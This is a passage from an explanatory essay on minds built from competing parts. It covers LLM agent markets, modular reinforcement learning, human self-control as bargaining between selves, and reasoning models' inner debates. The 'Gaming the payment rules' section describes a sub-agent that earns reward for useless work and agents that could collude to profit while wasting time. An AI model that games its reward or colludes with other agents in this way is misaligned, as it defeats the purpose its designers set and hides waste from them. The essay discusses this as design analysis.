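| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
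|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Finance, correct answers | 60.0% in the main test | 50.0% for a self-improving agent and for a group debate |
| Science, correct answers | 20.0% at best, 8.5% on average | 5.0% at best and 1.8% on average for a self-improving agent |
| Chip design, energy × time (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
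| Data transfer, cost (lower is better) | 657 at best, 673 on average | 930 for an evolving coding agent |

The mathematics result needs the most care. The main comparison is between the economy's best run, which scored 57.0%, and a single agent using the same Llama model, which scored 51.9%. The economy's average was 43.9%, 8 points below the single agent. Qi and colleagues also used an officially reported figure for the single agent instead of measuring it themselves, so the prompts and scoring may have been different. John (2026) repeats the main comparison in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute.

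The economy improved a great deal with training, as its untrained agents scored only 15.9%. Each agent could write only a few short sentences or lines of working at a time, so training produced a team that could solve problems no member could easily solve alone. The figures don't show that such a team usually beats one unrestricted agent at mathematics.

Small test sets make two of the other results uncertain. The finance and science tests had 20 questions each, so one question is worth 5 points. In finance, the economy beat the best alternatives by two questions. In science, it answered four questions correctly at its best, but fewer than two on average.

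On the chip task, where lower scores are better, a specialised search method scored 80.2, a single agent using a language model scored 43.1, and the economy, using the same model, scored 39.3. Most of the economy's advantage over the search method therefore came from the language model.

The data-transfer result is stronger, since even the economy's average cost was 28% below the coding agent's. Qi and colleagues point out that their system needed 30 rounds of training, while the coding agent used 300. But the economy may not have used less computing power, because one of its rounds could involve more than 20 actions, and every agent had to decide whether to bid before each one. According to John, the team still plans to compare the approaches using equal computing power.

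### What the market contributes

A group of agents might do well simply because it makes more attempts. Qi and colleagues tested this on the data-transfer task by running a similar group repeatedly, without evolution, and keeping its best result. The starting program had a cost of about 1,035 and the group reduced it only to 999, so repeated attempts were clearly not enough.

They also removed parts of the system in the finance task:

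| Version | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No mutations of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| One unrestricted agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the score by 4.5 points on average, which is less than one question. Removing either way of creating new agents lowered it much more. The system therefore seems to benefit mainly from rewriting prompts in response to success and failure, and much less from letting agents bid for each turn. The market still affects the rewriting, because wealth determines which agents survive and which produce new ones. In the mathematics task, changing the size of the rent or reward lowered the average score by 2 to 5 points.

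Some of the prompts show what the agents learned. In the data-transfer task, the agent that requested evaluations wasted them on changes that made no difference. Its descendants ran quick checks first and requested an evaluation only if they expected an improvement. In the science task, the executor's descendants learned to check their own equations. An early success took ten turns, three of them by a verifier, while a later one took three turns and used no verifier, although verifiers were still available.

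A market might also collapse into a single agent that does everything, but this did not happen when Qi and colleagues added a finance agent with access to all four tools. The agent briefly multiplied, then fell back to a single copy, while some specialist groups grew to between five and eight members. Its prompt had filled up with general advice, and the specialists had learned more precise rules for their own tools.

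### Gaming the payment rules

Chang's agent for moving left shows how a payment rule can reward useless work. The rule created money whenever the agent bid more than the price it paid, so the agent could profit without deceiving anyone. Conserving money prevents this, and bankruptcy removes an agent that regularly pays more than its work is worth. Charging rent also removes agents that do nothing.

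Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose two agents buy a turn from an outsider for 5, pass it back and forth six times and then sell it to another outsider for 8. The payments between them cancel out, so together they make 3 before rent, however much time they waste. Qi and colleagues prove that bankruptcy eliminates a cartel if every group of its members that might survive loses money in its dealings with outsiders. They acknowledge that a cartel that at least breaks even may survive and could become a monopoly. Their experiments don't test whether agents would learn to collude.

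Collusion would probably be a greater danger if the agents set their own bids and understood the market. In *Economy of Minds*, an agent can't change its bid, and the prompts published by Qi and colleagues contain instructions for its job but no instruction to make money. The program keeps the accounts and deletes the losers, which resembles natural selection more than negotiation.

### One reward for everyone

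These programs are more like an economy than Minsky's child is. Their code enforces deals by transferring the money as soon as an agent wins the bidding, so no agent can take its turn and refuse to pay. If the bids are accurate, the program acts as a single agent that maximises its expected reward.

But the agents never have to reconcile different terminal goals, because all their money ultimately comes from one reward that the designer defined. The carrier and the pourer compete over how to split the 10 units, not over whether the plant should get water. Their market is closer to the planner's internal prices than to the pizza committee.

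If the designer adds agents for cleaning floors and a reward for each clean room, the market can learn when the robot should clean and when it should water. But the rewards already fix the exchange rate between rooms and plants, as a single utility function would.

One of Chang and colleagues' experiments shows that the parts have little say in which goal the program pursues. They trained three sub-agents separately, one to open a red door, one to reach a green goal and one to reach a blue goal. A market of these sub-agents then learned to open the door and go to green, the only goal that earned a reward. When the researchers moved the reward to blue, the market adapted much faster than a conventional program that chose among the same three skills, partly because nobody had to compensate the sub-agent that went to green. That sub-agent had no veto and no reward of its own to defend, so it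 lost the auctions once reaching green stopped earning a reward.

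## Learning agents with a separate module for each need

In markets like these, all the money comes from a single reward. But an animal has several needs, and plenty of water doesn't make up for a lack of food. Designers can also give a learning program several needs, with a separate reward for each and a separate module that learns to collect it. The modules then have different goals but share one body.

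Many reinforcement learning programs learn a *Q-value* for each action in each situation, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking that action there.

### Adding up the values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a simple way to combine the modules. Each module reports its own Q-value for every available action. An *arbitrator* then picks the action a with the highest total in the current situation s:

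Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Because each module reports how it values the different actions, and not just its top-ranked one, the arbitrator can find a compromise that suits all the modules even though none of them ranks it first.

Separate modules can also have much less to learn. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to learn about 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf. A food module can ignore the wolf, and a wolf module can ignore the food, so each has only 625 arrangements to learn about.

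### Two modules at a fork

Adding up the modules' values can go wrong if each module's values assume that it will control later choices. Suppose an animal has a food module and a water module. It can eat a melon now, which is worth 0.7 to each module, or walk on to a fork with three paths.

| Path | Worth to food module | Worth to water module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to some grain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
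| Right, to a stream | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle, to a few berries | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

At the fork, the arbitrator will take the middle path. Walking on is therefore worth 1.2 and the melon is worth 1.4, so the animal should eat the melon.

Whether it does so depends on how the modules learn. In a common method called *Q-learning*, a module values an action as if it would also choose every later action. The food module expects to go left at the fork and the water module expects to go right, so each values the fork at 1. The total of 2 is higher than the melon's 1.4, so the animal leaves the melon, reaches the fork and gets 1.2. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because each module's estimate is accurate for the case where that module is in control.

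A method called *Sarsa* uses the action that the agent really takes next. After each step, the two methods move a module's estimate towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the module's highest Q-value in the next situation)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the module's Q-value for the action the agent takes next)

Here r is the module's reward for the step and γ is the discount factor for later rewards (1 in this example). With Sarsa, each module learns that the fork brings it 0.6, so the total for walking on is 1.2, and the animal eats the melon.

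Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent learns the best possible behaviour if its modules use Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning. The Sarsa modules all evaluate the same future, so their values add up to the value of that future for the whole agent. Each Q-learning module instead evaluates the future that would follow if the agent always took the actions best for that module, so the sum of their values is never lower than the best total they could get together. This overestimate is largest where the modules' best actions conflict most, so it tends to draw the agent towards those situations.

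Even with Sarsa, a food module that receives no information about the wolf can't predict when the wolf module will change the rabbit's course, so it can learn only an average over those interruptions. Tracking fewer things makes a module easier to train but may make its estimates rougher.

### Doubling one module's rewards

The total also depends on the units, as with any sum of utilities. If a programmer doubles all the food module's rewards, the module's preferences stay the same but the totals change, even if both modules use Sarsa.

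| Food module's rewards | Melon | Left | Right | Middle | What the animal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Eats the melon, and would take the middle path at the fork |
| Doubled | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | Eats the melon, but would go left at the fork |
| Tripled | 2.8 | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | Leaves the melon and goes left |

Doubling the food module's rewards gives it control of the choice at the fork, and the water module gets nothing there, even though the animal's hunger hasn't changed. In an auction, a module that overvalued its turns would have to pay for them, but here it pays nothing for the control it gains.

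Simpkins and Isbell tested this with their rabbit. The food module gained 1 for finding food and lost 0.1 on each step without finding any. The wolf module lost 1 for meeting the wolf and gained 0.1 on each step without meeting it. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, as might happen if a different programmer had written it, the rabbit that added up the modules' Q-values settled at a noticeably lower score.

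### Can any arbitrator be fair to every module?

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that no arbitrator can solve this problem completely. According to Simpkins and Isbell, the argument treats the modules as voters and applies Arrow's theorem. An ideal arbitrator would meet conditions like Arrow's. It would work with any set of modules, follow a unanimous preference, compare two actions without regard to a third, and not let one module always get its way. It would also make the same choice if a programmer multiplied all of one module's values by the same number. No arbitrator can meet all these conditions when there are three or more actions.

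This matters less in practice because a designer can often do without one of these properties. For example, an arbitrator that adds up Q-values is sensitive to the scale of each module's values. That does no harm if one team writes all the rewards on a common scale, which Simpkins and Isbell say was true of all the applied work before their paper, including systems for controlling robots and scheduling maintenance in the petroleum industry. But the team then has to decide how much food a drink is worth before the modules learn anything.

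An arbitrator could instead multiply the modules' values, much as the Nash bargaining solution does. At the fork, the middle path would score 0.36 and the others 0. Doubling the food module's rewards would raise the middle path's score to 0.72 and leave the others at 0, so the choice would stay the same. But this method can fail when modules have negative values, as modules for avoiding a wolf or a cliff do. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so an action with a large negative value in both modules could get a high score.

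Bhat and colleagues preferred to let one special module, a "benevolent dictator", always decide, but they did not specify how it would choose. Simpkins and Isbell supplied a method, Arbi-Q, in which this arbitrator learns from its own reward. In each situation it picks a module, and the rabbit takes the action that module ranks highest. The arbitrator learns to pick the wolf module when the wolf is near and the food module when it isn't. Multiplying a module's rewards by 10 doesn't change which action it ranks highest, and it didn't lower the rabbit's score.

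The comparison is somewhat biased towards Arbi-Q, because its arbitrator learned from the score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge both programs, while the program that added up Q-values did not. The score was 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step without food or wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf. Still, the two programs did about equally well when the modules' scales matched, so Arbi-Q's real advantage is that it can combine modules from different programmers.

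Using an arbitrator has two drawbacks. Somebody has to write the arbitrator's reward, which again fixes how much each need matters. And because the agent always takes some module's favourite action, it could never choose the middle path at the fork.

### Four needs in one body

Given these difficulties, it isn't obvious why anyone would split up a learner that could use a single reward. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests whether splitting helps an agent keep internal levels such as blood sugar near their targets, which is called *homeostasis*.

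Their simulated animal moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different area. It could see only the squares next to it and its internal level of each resource. Each level started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. It rose when the animal stood on the matching resource and fell by 0.004 every step. The animal had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its reserves ran down.

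One version used a single neural network with one combined reward. The other used four smaller networks, each with a reward for one level, and added up their Q-values. Both versions had about 1.09 million parameters, so the modular version had no advantage in size.

The first test concerned exploration. A learning program normally has to take random actions for a while, or it may settle for the first decent routine it finds. The single network did better the longer this random period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The modular version matched or beat the best single networks with a random period of only one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's actions provide exploration for the others. When the food module takes the animal to food, the water module can learn about places it would never have visited by itself.

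In the second test, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through the animal's life, far above any value the networks had encountered before. The other three levels stayed steady in the modular version, but drifted in the single network with no clear recovery.

This second result is harder to interpret, because the two versions differed in more than their number of networks. Let dᵢ be the distance between level i and its target. The four modules' rewards add up to the reduction in

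d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²

but the single network's reward was the reduction in

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

If the animal corrects another level that is 1 unit off while the fourth is stuck 15 units too high, the corrected level's module receives a reward of 1, as it would have before. The single network receives √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002, under the published formula. That left it almost nothing to learn from, so the formula may explain part of its failure. A single network rewarded for reducing the plain sum of squares would have been a better comparison.

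The modules also used Q-learning, so they should have made the same mistake as the animal that left its melon. The discount of 0.5 per step may have prevented most of the damage. A reward five steps away counts for only about 3% of its value, so a module's estimate is only slightly off if it wrongly assumes the module will be in control by then. Dulberg and colleagues chose this discount because it suited the single network best. Tasks that need longer plans would be a harder test.

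A later paper by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), extended the simulations to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without being told to and coped better when the environment changed. They also still maintained their internal levels well as the number of competing needs grew. The group attributes this partly to exploration and partly to the modules' more efficient representation of what they had to learn.

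More recent work has kept the basic design and varied the arbitrator. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies both picking one module at a time and weighting the modules differently, and it adds modules made of hand-written rules and logic. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of learning agents with bodily needs, describes the sub-agents in the 2023 simulations as learning independently and competing only when the agent selects an action.

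### Why a single purpose might produce conflict

If splitting helps a learner, evolution might have produced divided minds for the same reason. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyzed decision-making structures mathematically and found that when a system faces natural physiological limits, the best design can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the whole system has a single purpose. This was their answer to the objection that internal conflict seems wasteful when natural selection acts on the whole animal.

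The rabbit example roughly shows how a limit could do this. Suppose the rabbit's brain has room for 2,000 situations. A single learner that needs 15,625 won't fit, but two modules that need 625 each will. The food module will sometimes favour moving towards the wolf, but the rabbit may still live longer than it would with any other brain of that size.

This complicates the comparison with a restaurant kitchen, where the chefs are considerate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. If parts that understood the whole goal would require too many resources, a designer with one goal may do better to build parts that don't share it. But Livnat and Pippenger show only that conflict can belong to the best design under some limits. Neuroscience would have to establish whether human brains face such limits and whether their conflicts result from them.

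### Taking turns without a deal

Dulberg's modules behave a little like parties that have agreed to take turns. If the animal is 4 units short of water, gaining one unit reduces d² from 16 to 9, which gives the water module a reward of 7. If it is 1 unit short, the same gain gives a reward of 1. A neglected need therefore counts for more and more in the total until the animal attends to it. The household robot could use the same method to keep its plants alive.

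The arbitrator adds up the values the modules report, without any negotiation between them. A module that loses a decision gets no compensation, though its need grows more urgent, and it can't refuse to take part or threaten the others. If the modules use Sarsa, and their rewards share a scale and a discount, the whole agent maximises the expected sum of those rewards. This makes it a single expected utility maximiser, with exchange rates chosen by its designer. Simpkins and Isbell mention one attempt at closer cooperation between modules, a 1997 method called negotiated W-learning, which did worse than adding up Q-values on problems like the rabbit's.

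The lack of agreements becomes a weakness when some modules are more patient than others. Suppose the food module discounts by 0.5 per step and the water module by 0.9. The animal is two steps from a fork where it can have either grain worth 1 to the food module or a drink worth 0.8 to the water module. At that distance, the grain is worth 0.25 and the drink about 0.65, so the drink has the higher summed value. At the fork, the grain is worth 1 and the drink 0.8, so the animal eats the grain. Judged by its values two steps earlier, it would have done better to block the path to the grain.

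## A person resisting temptation: bargaining between present and future selves

Someone decides on Monday to skip dessert at Friday's dinner, then orders cheesecake on Friday. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that such a person is a series of selves with partly opposed interests. The Monday and Friday selves share a body and a memory, and both want to be healthy in ten years, but only the Friday self gets the pleasure of eating the cheesecake.

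On this account, willpower is a bargain between a person's present and future selves. Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, describes the will as a bargaining situation in which interests from different times partly cooperate and partly compete to survive.

### How a preference reverses

Ainslie's argument starts with the way people and animals value delayed rewards. In experiments, the value V of a reward falls with delay roughly according to the formula

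V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1 per day, and that a woman can have either 60 now or 100 tomorrow. The 60 is worth 60 to her and the 100 is worth 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60. Ten days earlier, the same two rewards were worth 60/11 = 5.5 and 100/12 = 8.3, and she would have chosen to wait. Her preference flips when the 60 is half a day away.

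This curve is a hyperbola. An agent with *exponential* discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction for each day of delay, would never switch its preference between two rewards as they got closer. If each day of delay halved the value, the agent would prefer 60 to 100 a day later, however far away both were.

This reversal in her preferences makes the woman vulnerable to a money pump. Ten days ahead, she would pay a little to exchange a claim on the 60 for a claim on the 100, and when the day came, she would pay again to switch back.

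### Five choices taken together

Suppose she faces the same choice every five days, and decides today how she will choose on all five occasions.

| Days until the choice | Value today of taking 60 | Value today of waiting for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.00 | 50.00 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 14.29 |
| 10 | 5.45 | 8.33 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.88 |
| 20 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Total | 82.06 | 83.05 |

Waiting now wins narrowly, but with four choices it would still lose, by 78.5 to 79.2. The later choices favour waiting because the curve flattens at long delays, where one more day makes little difference. Grouping the choices would not change an exponential discounter's choice, since the same option wins in every row.

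### Why today's self might keep the bargain

The woman would do even better, by today's values, if she took the 60 now and all her later selves waited, a plan worth 93.05. But each later self will face the same temptation, and if they all give in, she gets the plan worth 82.06. Ainslie, in *"Eyes open" self-control*, compares this to a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each party gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray.

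A person's present and future selves can't meet, and a later self can't punish an earlier one. Ainslie thinks self-prediction takes the place of punishment. If the woman takes the 60 today, she has evidence that she gives in to temptation, so she expects to give in next time too. This immediately lowers the future rewards she expects, which her present self cares about.

The size of this penalty depends on how strongly she treats one choice as evidence about later ones. She gives up 10 by waiting today. If the four later selves wait instead of giving in, she gains 10.99 by today's values. Waiting today is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the others at least 91 percentage points more likely to wait. In a series of twenty choices, an increase of 46 points would be enough. So a resolution about a lasting habit should be easier to keep than one about the next few weeks.

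The bargain also depends on what counts as breaking it. "No dessert on weekdays" leaves less room for excuses than "less dessert", and Ainslie stresses the value of such clear lines. Someone who can say that a birthday doesn't count may eat the cheesecake without changing their forecast of their later choices. The prospect of later choices can even become an excuse, as when today's self eats cheesecake because it expects tomorrow's self to have fruit.

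The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that evidence about the future isn't a reason to act. If today's choice only reveals what the woman will do later, waiting doesn't improve her later choices, just as hiding a bank statement doesn't pay off a debt. Ainslie's account therefore works only if today's choice influences the later ones. It plausibly does, because her later selves will remember it and base their own forecasts on it. A person with no memory of past choices could not bargain this way.

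In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) calls this kind of self-control *resolve* and distinguishes it from *suppression*, in which a person keeps their attention off the temptation or dampens its appeal. Someone who looks away from the dessert trolley is using suppression, and the bargaining model does little to explain this.

### Testing the effect in people and rats

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the idea on students in 2001. The students faced five weekly choices between a smaller amount of money at once and a larger amount a week later. One group chose freely each week. A second group did too, but the experimenters suggested to them that their first choice was a good indication of their later ones. A third group had to choose for all five weeks at the start. A second experiment used pizza instead of money.

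*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 review, covers this work and a similar study of smokers. It reports that people became more patient after the suggestion, and more patient still when they had to choose for the whole series. Of the four experiments on grouped choices it found, three had positive results.

Only the suggestion tests Ainslie's bargain, because when students choose for five weeks at once, the experimenter enforces the deal and no later self can break it. The evidence for the suggestion is weaker. Stein and Madden (2021) point out in *Choice bundling, unpacked* that it had a statistically significant effect on Kirby and Guastello's students when the reward was pizza, but not when it was money.

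Rats can't follow a suggestion, but they can make a single choice that determines several rewards. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One immediately delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar water, and the other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In some sessions each press brought one reward, while in others it brought the same reward three times, six seconds apart, before the rat could choose again.

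The rats chose the delayed reward more often when rewards came in threes. The difference was largest when the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, since almost any rat would take an immediate 150 and refuse an immediate 25. The difference was clear in the first half of the experiment (p < 0.001) and weaker in the second (p = 0.03). The result supports the idea that the hyperbolically discounted values of a series of rewards add together. It doesn't show that rats make deals with their later selves, because one press determined all three rewards.

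Earlier experiments on people had another problem. A series of rewards adds up to a larger total than a single reward, and people are more patient about larger sums. Stein and Madden kept the totals fixed. They offered 252 people a hypothetical choice between $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, and adjusted the delay until the two seemed about equally good. For single payments, the typical delay was 266 days. It rose to 443 days per instalment when they split each total into three instalments, and to 715 with nine. On average, the results were close to what the hyperbolic formula predicts, but people varied too much for Stein and Madden to confirm the formula.

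For temptations such as smoking, the delayed outcome is usually a loss. In a study of 302 smokers, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) found that grouping choices together increased the weight participants gave to delayed gains, and increased it even more for delayed losses (*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*).

### A planner and its doers

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divided the person differently, into one *planner*, who cares about the person's whole life, and a succession of *doers*, each of whom exists for one period and cares only about that period. They compared the planner to the owner of a company and the doers to employees whose interests differ from the owner's.

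The planner can control a doer by changing what it wants, for example by making it feel guilty about spending, or by imposing a rule that removes some of its options. Suppose today's doer can take 60 or leave 100 for tomorrow's doer. Today's doer gets nothing from the 100, so promises about the future can't persuade it to wait. The planner must make it feel more than 60 units of guilt about taking the money, or lock the money up the night before.

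In the planner-doer model, the planner manages the doers rather than bargaining with them, since they have nothing to trade and no right to refuse. The model explains well why people use savings plans that they can't withdraw from, but it is less clear where the planner gets its power or why it sometimes loses. In Ainslie's account no self has a special position, so patience has to be worthwhile for whichever self is in control.

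Kirby and Guastello's suggestion condition gives some reason to prefer Ainslie's version, because a doer that cares only about today should ignore a remark about what today's choice implies for next month. Thaler and Shefrin could answer that the remark gives the planner a better way to make the doer feel guilty, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

### Parts that differ only in patience

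Ainslie derives a conflict between selves from hyperbolic discount curves. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv show in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) that, conversely, a conflict between parts can produce such curves. In their model, every part discounts exponentially, so it never changes its mind. The parts share whatever the group consumes and differ only in patience.

Suppose a mind has a patient part, which multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each period of delay, and an impatient part, which multiplies it by 0.5. The mind chooses according to the average of their valuations, which is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights.

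| Choice | Smaller, earlier reward | Larger, later reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 now or 13 next period | 10 | 13 × 0.7 = 9.1 |
| 10 in two periods or 13 in three | 10 × 0.53 = 5.3 | 13 × 0.427 = 5.55 |

The mind takes 10 now, but plans to wait for the 13 when both rewards are two periods further off, even though neither part has changed its preference. In the immediate choice, taking 10 matters more to the impatient part (by 3.5) than waiting matters to the patient part (by 1.7). Two periods ahead, the impatient part's stake falls to 0.88, below the patient part's 1.38, because the impatient part cares little about rewards that distant.

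Other rules share this problem with the weighted average. Jackson and Yariv prove that if the parts differ in patience, and the whole must agree with them whenever they are unanimous, a smooth utility function for the whole can be consistent over time only if it follows one part alone. Majority voting doesn't help, since it can produce cycles.

Their mathematics also leads back to Ainslie. If a mind contains a great many parts, with discount factors δ spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average valuation of a reward t periods away is

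∫₀¹ δᵗ dδ = 1/(1 + t)

This is Ainslie's hyperbola with k equal to 1. A group of consistent sub-agents could therefore produce the inconsistent behaviour of one person. But the biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a single agent with no parts could behave the same way if it was unsure how likely a delayed reward was to disappear before it arrived, so the shape of the curve is not evidence that the parts exist.

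### Letting the weights shift

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the impossibility depends on a hidden assumption. Jackson and Yariv's mind weighs its parts in the same way every time it makes a choice. If the weights can change, the mind can follow its original plan. The rule is to multiply each part's weight by its own discount factor after every period:

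new w₁ : new w₂ = 0.9w₁ : 0.5w₂

After two periods, the patient part has 76% of the weight. The mind then values 10 now at 10 and 13 next period at about 10.5, so it waits as it had planned. After ten periods, the patient part has more than 99% of the weight.

Millner and Heal defend this with a story about identical twins who inherit a fortune at 60. Ada spends her half quickly and Bertha saves hers. A planner who always gave the twins equal weight would return ten years later, take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would think this unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed spending her half.

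The twins can avoid the problem by keeping separate bank accounts, but parts of a mind that share every meal and holiday can't. They have to rely on the shifting weights, and the impatient part would gain by demanding equal weights again each morning. The arrangement works only if something enforces it, as with the contract over pizza vetoes.

Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which participants chose on behalf of groups whose members differed in patience. About three quarters of the participants favoured earlier rewards more strongly in near choices than in distant ones, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal point out that every participant made one-off choices between fixed schedules. Someone who prefers 10 now to 13 next period, but plans to wait when both rewards are distant, may still carry out that plan. To test consistency, experimenters would have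 to ask the same person again when the time came.

### Paying a bank to enforce the deal

People who can't always keep bargains with their future selves may want outside help. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, reports a field trial in the Philippines that tested whether they do. A bank offered 710 randomly chosen customers an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they chose. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so customers got nothing in return for losing access to their money.

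Even so, 202 of them (28%) opened an account. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about near rewards than distant ones were especially likely to sign up, as one would expect if they foresaw that their preferences would reverse.

Some customers may have wanted to protect the money from a spouse or relative rather than from themselves. Most of those offered the account turned it down, perhaps because they trusted their own resolve, didn't foresee a problem or might need the cash in an emergency. The trial is still good evidence that a substantial minority of people will accept a real restriction to make themselves stick to a plan.

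### Looking for the parts in the brain

None of this shows that a brain contains separate parties, but in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues claimed to have found two. They scanned people choosing between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later. Several regions linked to emotion and reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the payments was available that day. Regions in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active in every choice, and relatively more active when people chose to wait. These results looked like an impatient system competing with a patient one.

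Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher disputed this in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value during Intertemporal Choice* (2007). They offered people $20 immediately or a larger sum later, and inferred from each person's choices how much the delayed sums were worth to them. If the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen with delay faster than the person's valuation did. Instead, activity and valuation fell together. The regions seemed to represent how much the whole person, whether patient or impatient, valued the reward.

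An immediate reward is also usually more valuable, which could explain McClure and colleagues' result without an impatient system. In a further study in 2010, Kable and Glimcher found that activity in these regions didn't depend on whether an immediate reward was present. People in that study also didn't necessarily make the impulsive reversals that hyperbolic discounting predicts. This is a problem for Ainslie too, because the selves in his model have nothing to bargain about if preferences don't reverse.

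Other experiments suggest that some brain regions influence the choice without forming a rival valuation system. Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters in 2009 while they chose foods. In all the dieters, activity in one region of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of the food. In those with good self-control, this activity reflected health as well as taste, and a lateral prefrontal region appeared to adjust it. In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of the rewards did not change.

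Figner's experiment comes closest to disabling a part and seeing which goal suffers. It shows that self-control depends on machinery that valuation does not need. This fits Thaler and Shefrin's planner or Ainslie's suppression better than a deal between equals. Brain scans are too coarse to rule out a negotiation among smaller groups of cells, whose result might appear as one overall value, but these findings can be explained without one.

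### One goal at a time

The objection raised about the restaurant kitchen, that people work on only one subgoal at a time, also counts against bargaining inside a human mind. Many drives may compete in parallel for control of the brain's planning machinery, but a drive waiting for its turn has no planner of its own, so it can't work out an offer or a threat.

Behaviour that looks like scheming between sub-agents may come from a simple learned association. Someone might order a takeaway in a rush, before thinking about the price, because they have learned that thinking about prices feels unpleasant and that ordering quickly ends the feeling. This kind of association can defeat a long-term goal such as saving money, even if the part of the person that wants food never plans to hide the price from the part that wants to save.

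Researchers disagree about how much of this bargaining happens in the background. People deceive themselves about their motives in ways that can look well planned, especially where status is involved, and some researchers take this as a sign that goals act strategically against one another. Others answer that the whole person did the planning earlier, when one goal had their full attention, and has since forgotten it.

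If people do plan for only one goal at a time, the human mind is a poor example of a committee whose members negotiate simultaneously. This objection is weaker against Ainslie's account, because his selves take turns. Monday's self can use the mind's full capacity for planning to set a rule for Friday or ask a bank to lock up the money. Friday's self will have the same capacity and may use it to find an exception to the rule.

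## Language models: inner debate and competing personas

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can't write out two lines of thought side by side, much as a person may be able to plan for only one goal at once. But its writing can read like an argument between several people. This is most obvious in *reasoning models*, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing before they answer. Halfway through a problem, such a model may write "Wait, that can't be right" and start again.

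Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models reason better because they simulate a debate among different perspectives. The title echoes Minsky's "society of mind".

### Counting the voices

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models, including a close relative of each reasoning model. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked each model's working for signs of conversation. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, three of these signs appeared in the reasoning models, after allowing for the length of the working.

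| Sign of conversation | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question and answers it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifts to another perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Reconciles conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

In DeepSeek-R1, these signs were more common on harder problems.

Gemini also estimated how many voices each reasoning trace contained. It filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice, described the voice's expertise and assigned each word to a voice. It found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about a chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. It found seven when DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about hatred, including one that objected when a new version added an idea that wasn't in the original. The voices in reasoning models differed widely in how agreeable or anxious they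 seemed, but nearly all were diligent.

To check this method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates and asked Gemini to work out who said what. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). It assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

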